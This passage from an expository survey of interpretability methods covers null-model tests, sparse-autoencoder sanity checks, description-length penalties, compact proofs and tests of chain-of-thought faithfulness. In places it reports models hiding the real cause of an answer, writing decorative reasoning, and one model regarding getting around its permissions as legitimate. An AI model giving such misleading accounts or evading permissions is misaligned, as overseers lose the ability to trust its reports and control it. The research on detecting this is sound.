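However, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most successful explanations, including those of Lindsey and colleagues, concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They studied a model that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. They tried to trace these errors to particular heads and blocks, though not with attribution graphs, and had little success. The best intervention on such parts fixed only 8.9% of the errors, and the part of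 the input that mattered varied from case to case.

These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model is *not* taking a certain step. An attribution graph may omit the step because it involves attention, is part of an error term, or disappeared when the transcoder shortened a chain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

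## Random networks and a price on complexity

Attribution graphs can miss steps that a model takes. A method can also report steps that aren't there. To find out how easily this happens, researchers can apply the method to a *null model*, a system that they know lacks the steps, such as a randomly initialised network. Another safeguard is to penalise an explanation for every step it adds, so that each step has to account for enough of the data to outweigh the penalty.

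### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. Testing 10,000 spots, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should produce about 500 false alarms.

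Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, and collect cases in which its methods gave plausible results for random networks:

- *Feature attribution* highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that the highlighted images could still look plausible after they had randomised the model's weights.
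- *Probes*, trained to read quantities from activations, recovered linguistic information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.
- *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features, found features in random language models that seemed to have clear meanings.
- *Causal methods* are affected too, since flexible alignment maps can fit an algorithm to a random network.

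The paper also reports a small demonstration with the language model BERT. The researchers gave a randomly initialised copy 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random network holds information about its input, whereas a dead brain holds none about photographs. The word "terrible" produces much the same activations wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn to use them. The probe's success does show that the information is present, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network computed it. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not prevent this mistake.

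### Testing a score against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many randomised copies, then count how many copies score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose a method finds a three-step explanation of a trained network and gives it a score of 0.90. The researchers run the method on 200 random networks and find explanations that score 0.90 or more in 30 of them. Then p = 31/201, or about 0.15. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would have about a 15% chance of ranking this high, so the score is weak evidence that the explanation reflects anything the network learned. p would fall below 0.05 only if 9 or fewer of the 200 random networks scored 0.90 or more.

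The added 1s count the trained network as one of the group, so p can never be zero. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so 20 can be enough for a basic check.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Their accuracy therefore can't establish that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers.

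For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can get most answers from the word's identity, which random layers preserve.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The researchers kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly and were clearly ahead of the random ones by the end. The trained layers therefore add some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

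The last task also shows that the choice of null model changes what the comparison tests. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything, and randomising everything except the word representations tests whether the later layers did. Other null models shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy.

Méloux and colleagues write that no dead-salmon results can remain if the test randomises all the weights. This is slightly too strong, because up to one random network in 20 will still pass at a significance threshold of 0.05. Anyone who tests dozens of possible steps also needs to correct for the number of tests, to avoid the error that the original salmon study demonstrated.

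The authors call the test a very low bar. Passing it shows that the score depends on training, but not that the steps are the right ones. A parasite feature, for example, could pass easily, because it may connect two directions that the network learned but never uses together.

### Explanations as estimates

For this reason, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which could have come out differently and has stated alternatives. They ask researchers to specify three things:

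- the questions that the explanation should answer, such as "what would the model output if this activation were zero?", and how much weight each has
- the set of explanations under consideration
- how to measure the error in an answer

An explanation is then judged by its average error over the questions. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus this average when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. If even the best candidate has a large error, the right explanation is not in the set. If several candidates tie for the smallest error, the explanation is not identifiable, and researchers should report all of them.

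Researchers can't make an explanation unique by testing it on fewer questions, because every explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers the smaller set correctly.

However, researchers can make an explanation look unique by considering fewer alternatives. If they allow only one candidate, they will always find a single best explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't prevent this. It only requires researchers to report the restriction, so that readers can recognise it as an assumption.

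### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each original weight matrix. In another, they kept the learned word representations and randomised the rest. In a control, every occurrence of a word got new random numbers, so "river" was represented differently each time.

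To score the features, they had a large language model read texts in which a feature was active and describe the feature. They then gave a language model other texts with some words marked, and it had to judge from the description whether those words had activated the feature. If the description is good, these judgements are accurate.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier study of single-layer transformers, in which such scores separated trained from random networks.

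The trained and random models had different features, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low, because features responded to only one word or a few. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score, although recognising "river" takes no learning. In the control, words had no stable activations, so even features like this were impossible.

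Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one. Their result concerns averages over many features, which may hide abstract features in the trained model. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They did not test whether changing a feature has the effect its description implies. The case for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku rests mainly on such interventions, so their result doesn't refute it.

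### Random parts in the autoencoder

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and randomise part of the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. The researchers fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a softer version, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

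The table gives the paper's main comparison.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because it involves intervening on the model. But "partly random" features can still have considerable room to learn. In the softer version, a direction can turn by up to 37° from its starting point. These results are therefore better evidence that the measures are easy to score well on than that trained features are no better than random ones.

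Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 of 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation, which would normally seem reasonably good, but one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

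Real activations have no known set of correct features to compare against, but researchers can check whether repeated runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

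### How researchers learned to distrust probes

Researchers who used probes faced the same problem years earlier. If a probe can predict parts of speech from a model's activations, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task by itself.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to separate these possibilities. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With invented numbers, a large probe might score 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a smaller one scores 95% and 70%. The smaller probe is slightly less accurate, but its higher selectivity makes its result better evidence about the model.

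Voita and Titov (2020) quantified this concern in bits. They imagined two people who both have a model's activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and almost 0 when q is close to 1.

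The total is a *description length*. It is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few labels, and long if it first has to memorise many of them. Two equally accurate probes may therefore have very different description lengths.

### What each step has to pay for

The same idea applies to explanations with intermediate steps. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best account of some data is the one with the smallest total:

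total cost = bits to state the account + bits to correct its errors

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers that look random, so listing them takes 1,000 bits. One account of the answers takes 900 bits to state and gets every answer right. Another takes 200 bits, plus 100 more to correct about a dozen wrong answers. The second account is better by this measure because it takes 300 bits in total rather than 900, although it is less accurate. The perfect account is hardly shorter than the list, so it captures little pattern in the answers.

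This makes it harder to rescue an explanation by adding exceptions. Naming one of 1,000 inputs takes about 10 bits, and correcting a single error saves at most that many, so an exception for one input never reduces the total. A further step reduces it only by correcting many errors at once.

The penalty on complexity also excludes many unconstrained steps. In the story about the chatbot that first estimates a user's shoe size, the final rule can already consult the whole request, so including the estimate lengthens the explanation without shortening the rule. If the step is an arbitrary list of 1,000 values, stating it takes 1,000 bits, and the correction that turns it into the model's answers will usually take about another 1,000. The explanation is then about twice as long as a plain list of those answers.

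A short explanation of a model's outputs may still get the intermediate steps wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat explanation as a kind of compression, but they count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. To bear on faithfulness in this sense, a penalty on complexity has to apply to claims about the network's internals.

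### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to penalize complexity. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound high.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. According to the researchers' explanation, a transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention.

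Without any explanation, we could prove the accuracy by running a transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, or almost 17 million. The explanation allows shortcuts because, for example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and the parts that direct attention work separately from the parts that copy. With these facts, one proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers to derive a guarantee for all the others. More ambitious proofs also use the pattern in how attention increases.

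| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, whereas the result of an ablation depends on the replacement values that researchers choose. A false explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee or a long proof, but it can't produce a false guarantee.

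This makes compact proofs one of the strictest tests of an explanation. An idle step doesn't improve the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. They also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for a given proof length.

The method's strictness also limits it. Even these tiny transformers contain small, noise-like irregularities. These do little harm in practice, but unless we know how they combine, the proof has to cover the worst case at every stage, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

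### Which kind of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate compact proofs favourably in *Evaluating Explanations*, which assesses interpretability methods by *explanatory virtues*, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and consider simplicity, success on new data and being "hard to vary" the most important for choosing between explanations.

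Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* counts the things an explanation posits, *conciseness* is its length in bits, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,000 features and describes each input with three of them. A second autoencoder has a separate feature for each of the 166 million possible sets of three, so it needs only one per input. If we count active features, the second is three times as simple. But naming one of 166 million features takes about 27 bits, exactly as many as naming three out of 1,000, and the second autoencoder's list of features is 166,000 times as long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing the count of active features with a description length helped to prevent this splitting of features.

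The physicist David Deutsch introduced the idea that good explanations are *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it a formula:

score = log(probability of the data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, the score is the negative of the total number of bits in the earlier example, so the two accounts score −300 and −900. The definition considers only small edits, so the 900-bit account could also be hard to vary despite its lower score. Because rival explanations can each be hard to vary in this sense, we still have to compare them directly.

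By this standard, they find autoencoders questionable. Some features have little effect on the model's output, which makes their values free parameters, and researchers often enlarge the list of features without clear justification. Circuits explain cause and effect better, but researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom look for parts that several tasks share. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is accurate and testable, but it simplifies nothing.

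### When the simplest account is wrong

Which of two explanations is shorter can depend on the language we state them in, as the two XOR formulas from the beginning show. If the available operations are AND, OR and NOT, "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" uses four operations and "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)" uses five. If the language has only OR and a single operation for "AND NOT", the second formula needs just three operations, while the first needs four because a AND b has to be written as "a AND NOT (a AND NOT b)".

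The choice of language matters less when the data are long enough. The shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages can differ in length only by a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages. But the translator may be longer than the explanations we want to compare, so this limit is little help when the explanations are close in length.

Training also doesn't have to produce the mechanism we find simplest. In the toy XOR networks, the first formula is true of the sum network and the second is true of the difference network. If we always prefer the shorter formula, we pick the same one for both networks, whichever language we choose, and are wrong about one of them. The small transformer that learned modular addition through waves is a trained example, since most people could describe ordinary carrying much more briefly.

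A short description may also be hard to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

Sometimes a preference for simpler explanations doesn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues describe a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B. As in the double XOR network, either route is enough, so the smallest circuits that work are A alone and B alone. These circuits differ only in which part they use, so any measure of simplicity that treats A and B alike gives them the same score.

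The correct account, in which both parts contribute, is the longest of the three, so a penalty on length counts against it. Interventions rule out the other two. When X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the account that mentions only A in the same way. In this network, we know in advance which parts to force. In a large model, one route may take over from another only in certain contexts, and Méloux and colleagues regard finding the interventions that would separate the routes as an open problem.

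## Predicting new cases, and explanations given in words

Forcing an internal part to a chosen value requires access to the network and some idea of which part to change, such as a neuron to ablate or a direction to swap. Many explanations of language models provide neither. For example, a person may say that the model misread the question, or the model may write out its own reasoning. Such explanations may still predict how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and we can check those predictions.

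### A claim that rules something out

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, makes an odd mistake when it explains a short JavaScript function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma says it lies between 2 and 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses recorded by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

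Suppose one person explains Gemma's errors by saying that it takes the range from the parameter names, and so treats "max" as the upper limit. Another says that Gemma forms an overall impression of the code and answers from that. If we rename the parameters "a" and "b" and change nothing else, most of the errors should disappear if the first explanation is right. The second explanation is compatible with any result, because it doesn't specify whether the new names would change Gemma's impression.

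To test an explanation in words, we look for an edit that would change the claimed step, predict what the model should do after it, and decide beforehand what result would count as failure. In this case, the errors fell to 1 in 30. The table also shows the results of the other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
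| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The row for the function by itself rules out the surrounding code, an animation of rain, as the cause of the errors. The rows for single names are more surprising, because each name alone causes few errors. The study's final explanation is that the two names together mislead Gemma. Because that explanation summarises these results, a fair test of it would need new names, such as "high" and "low".

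The last row shows why the criterion for failure has to be set before the experiment is run. A rival explanation was that Gemma notices the problem but avoids mentioning a bug in order to be helpful. The AI agent that ran the experiments counted this as refuted because many errors remained when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs also halved the error rate, which a supporter of the rival explanation could count as a success. Elsewhere in the study, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by at most 15. This edit falls between those thresholds, so the result is inconclusive by that standard.

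### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos complained that much of the field was building intuitions instead of hypotheses that could fail. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues take up this criticism and single out attention heatmaps and similar pictures, which may help researchers think about a model without committing them to any result.

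They propose that interpretation could be used to evaluate models, alongside benchmark scores. It could trace known faults to their causes, reveal bad mechanisms behind good answers, and anticipate failures that no benchmark covers. They argue that it can do this only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

They show why prediction is needed with the example of a system that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the system to choose the masculine article. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Every training sentence fits both explanations, but a sentence about a male teacher could distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if it detects men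 and inactive if it detects doctors.

Lee and colleagues apply their three criteria to four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention patterns, and models trained to use concepts chosen by experts. They rate none of the four as meeting all three criteria. The ratings are judgements in a position paper, so they show where Lee and colleagues see gaps but don't measure the size of those gaps.

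### Predictions with and without a look inside

Karvonen and colleagues found the randomNum case with CHIVE, an automated procedure for discovering and explaining odd behaviour. The team came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and most of the prompts came from real conversations between users and chatbots. CHIVE works as follows:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
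3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The researchers use only the measured results and don't assume that the explanations are correct. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an edit that the agent selected as worth trying.

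They then used the claims to evaluate interpretability tools. Each predictor was a language model that read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations), a *natural-language autoencoder* (which describes an activation in words), and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

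The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a true claim as more probable than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
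| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more consultations.

The tools changed the predictors' answers but didn't reliably improve them. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor accepted the plausible intermediate step that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, and wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

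The tools' descriptions usually covered the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions made that connection explicit for only three of the 479 claims where the edit had an effect.

### What the result implies about the tools

The comparison covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded interventions because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. The result is therefore not evidence against interchange interventions, or against attribution graphs, which use the network's weights as well as its activations.

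The tools could also add little in these conversations, since the cause was usually visible in the prompt. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a secret or a strange habit, where the activations contained information that appeared nowhere in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. This weakens the defence that the tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test. Choosing between plausible causes seems to be harder than suggesting them, and the tools did not help with that choice.

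Anthropic also uses such tools to report what a model believed, for example that it regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE does not test whether these reports are true. But Karvonen and colleagues point out in a post about the study that the report about permissions is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought this was illegitimate, which is a prediction about an altered case. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them.

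### Fixing the standard before seeing the data

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks whether a model that explains an earlier answer draws on what caused that answer or makes up a story to fit it. So that he would know the cause, he added a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third did so 6.4% of the time.

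Silence doesn't settle the question, because the explanation might depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept, and paired each with a control designed to expose a false positive:

- *A few parts carry most of the effect.* The control is a random set of parts of the same kind from the same layers.
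- *Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation run.* The control copies them from a run in which the expert named another option.
- *A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named, and editing it has an effect.* One control is a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

He wrote down the rule for the third test before opening the final data. The edit had to have a measurable effect, and the control had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty. The control's effect also had to be small compared with the effect of naming a different option in the prompt.

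The first two kinds of evidence failed their controls. For example, copied activations shifted the output by 0.194 when they came from a run with the same expert opinion and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different one. Apparently, almost any copied activations would have shifted the output by about as much.

The third kind came closer to passing. The fitted directions captured 94–97% of the relevant variation on new examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing the fitted direction had a clear effect, larger than the effect of editing a random direction with similar geometry. But editing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so the claim failed. The claim would have passed if the random direction had been the only control.

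A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed for one of two types of edit. However, those edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the edits in the controls, which could explain the advantage. The effect was also only about 0.05% of what naming another option in the prompt would produce. The rule set no minimum effect size, and Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the doubts about it without changing the rule. The other type of edit shows why the final test was needed, because it had a measurable effect in this model on the data used to finalise the design, but the effect disappeared in the final test.

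Failure under this standard means "not established", and Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations ignore the expert. This caution is warranted because the edits changed activations at only one position. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so there was another bypass: later computation could read the sentence directly.

### Written reasoning as a list of steps

Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Each sentence in it looks like an intermediate step whose meaning is already given in words. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set conditions for taking such steps at face value. One condition is that the answer must depend on the steps, so that replacing a statement with its opposite would change the conclusion. Another is that the steps must include everything relevant that influenced the answer.

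We can test the first condition by editing the text and letting the model continue. Suppose a model adds 111 and 435 by writing "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". There are three kinds of edit:

- *Deleting* a step shows whether the model can do without it. But a shorter text also gives the model less computation before it answers, and this alone might cause an error.
- *Altering* a step gives a more exact prediction. If we change the second sum to "611 + 30", a model that uses the written numbers should continue with 641. Any other error would not support the claim.
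- *Replacing* a step with one from another problem works like an interchange intervention, except that the swapped value is in the text.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by altering it. The method adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, makes the model answer at once, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The paper calls a step "decorative" if the change has little effect. The method also alters the surrounding steps. This is a sensible precaution because if two steps contain the same result, changing only one may not affect the answer, just as removing one half of the double XOR network left its answers intact.

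Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, ran the alteration test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using 256 additions of three-digit numbers. On average, the next number followed from the altered one only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time, so it must have had another source for that answer.

When the model could continue freely, it pointed out and corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 10%, it invented an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer, and in the remaining 13.3%, it gave the right answer without accounting for the error. The last two groups look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The corrections are ambiguous, because the model may have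 checked the sum or may have detected a conflict between the sum and an answer it had reached by other means.

### When the test changes the dependence

Kang and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the low figure of 39.3% means most written steps are decoration. For the second sum in the chain, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. When they forced the attention heads to use patterns recorded from other problems with no altered steps, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from altered problems, it was 14.7%, so fixing the patterns was not enough by itself to produce the increase.

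The model apparently detects an error and attends elsewhere, so in an ordinary run it may depend on the written number much more than the simple test suggests. Backup heads in GPT-2 similarly take over after an ablation, but here a single wrong digit is enough to cause the change. Forcing attention patterns is also an unusual intervention, so 73.3% is not a clean measurement of normal dependence either.

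Addition is easy for this model, which gives it other ways to reach the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered single steps in three models' reasoning, cut off the rest and made the models continue. The models depended more on the written steps when a task was harder for them, ignoring their own reasoning on easy tasks and following the corrupted steps on hard ones. Jia and Mu see both results as a problem for monitoring, since even when models follow their steps, an error may spread before a monitor can intervene. For explanation, the result on hard tasks is encouraging, because a step that the model follows is at least part of how it gets its answer.

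### Steps that are used but incomplete

A written step can pass this test and still leave out the main cause. Once a model has written its reasoning, its answer can depend on both the prompt x and the written reasoning s(x), which we wrote earlier as g(x, s(x)). Changing the reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed shows whether the answer depends on s. To test for other causes, we have to keep the reasoning fixed and change the prompt. If the answer changes, the written reasoning left out something that affects it.

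Even an answer that depends entirely on the model's written reasoning may have an undisclosed cause, because something in the prompt determined what the model wrote. In a possible case described by Karvonen and colleagues, they gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

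The remark about the hit show might still have affected the choice. Perhaps the model wrote something favourable about whichever show came first, and the remark then led it to choose that show. Deleting the remark would then change the answer, so it would count as a step the model uses. But a reader who relied on the remark would wrongly expect the same choice after the list was reordered.

Omissions like this are common when researchers plant the cause of a model's answer. In one experiment reported by Barez and colleagues, the prompt contained a suggested answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion's influence only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model can also describe a method that it doesn't seem to use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have carried the 1.

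### Predicting well for the wrong reason

An explanation can also predict new cases correctly while describing the wrong mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and say that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. In the randomNum case, Gemma might work out the correct range internally, only for the association with "max" and "min" to override it, or it might never work out the range. Under either account, renaming the parameters would remove the error. To tell which is correct, we would have to look for the correct upper limit in Gemma's activations and test whether changing it has any effect.

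Another of the study's experiments shows that a good prediction may depend little on knowledge of a model's insides. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour. The two models did equally well, both at this task and when trained to predict Llama. The researchers found no sign that a model had an advantage in predicting itself, and either model could have learned these patterns from behaviour alone.

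A correct prediction also doesn't show that the explanation helped. The predictors in the CHIVE study scored about 0.8 with no explanation, so the fair measure is how much an explanation raises that score. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong ones.

A programmer who wants Gemma to describe randomNum correctly can rename the parameters without knowing which account of its internal mechanism is true. Other remedies depend on the mechanism. If Gemma computes the correct range but overrides it, strengthening the range's influence on the answer might fix the error whatever the parameters are called. That remedy can't work if Gemma never computes the range.
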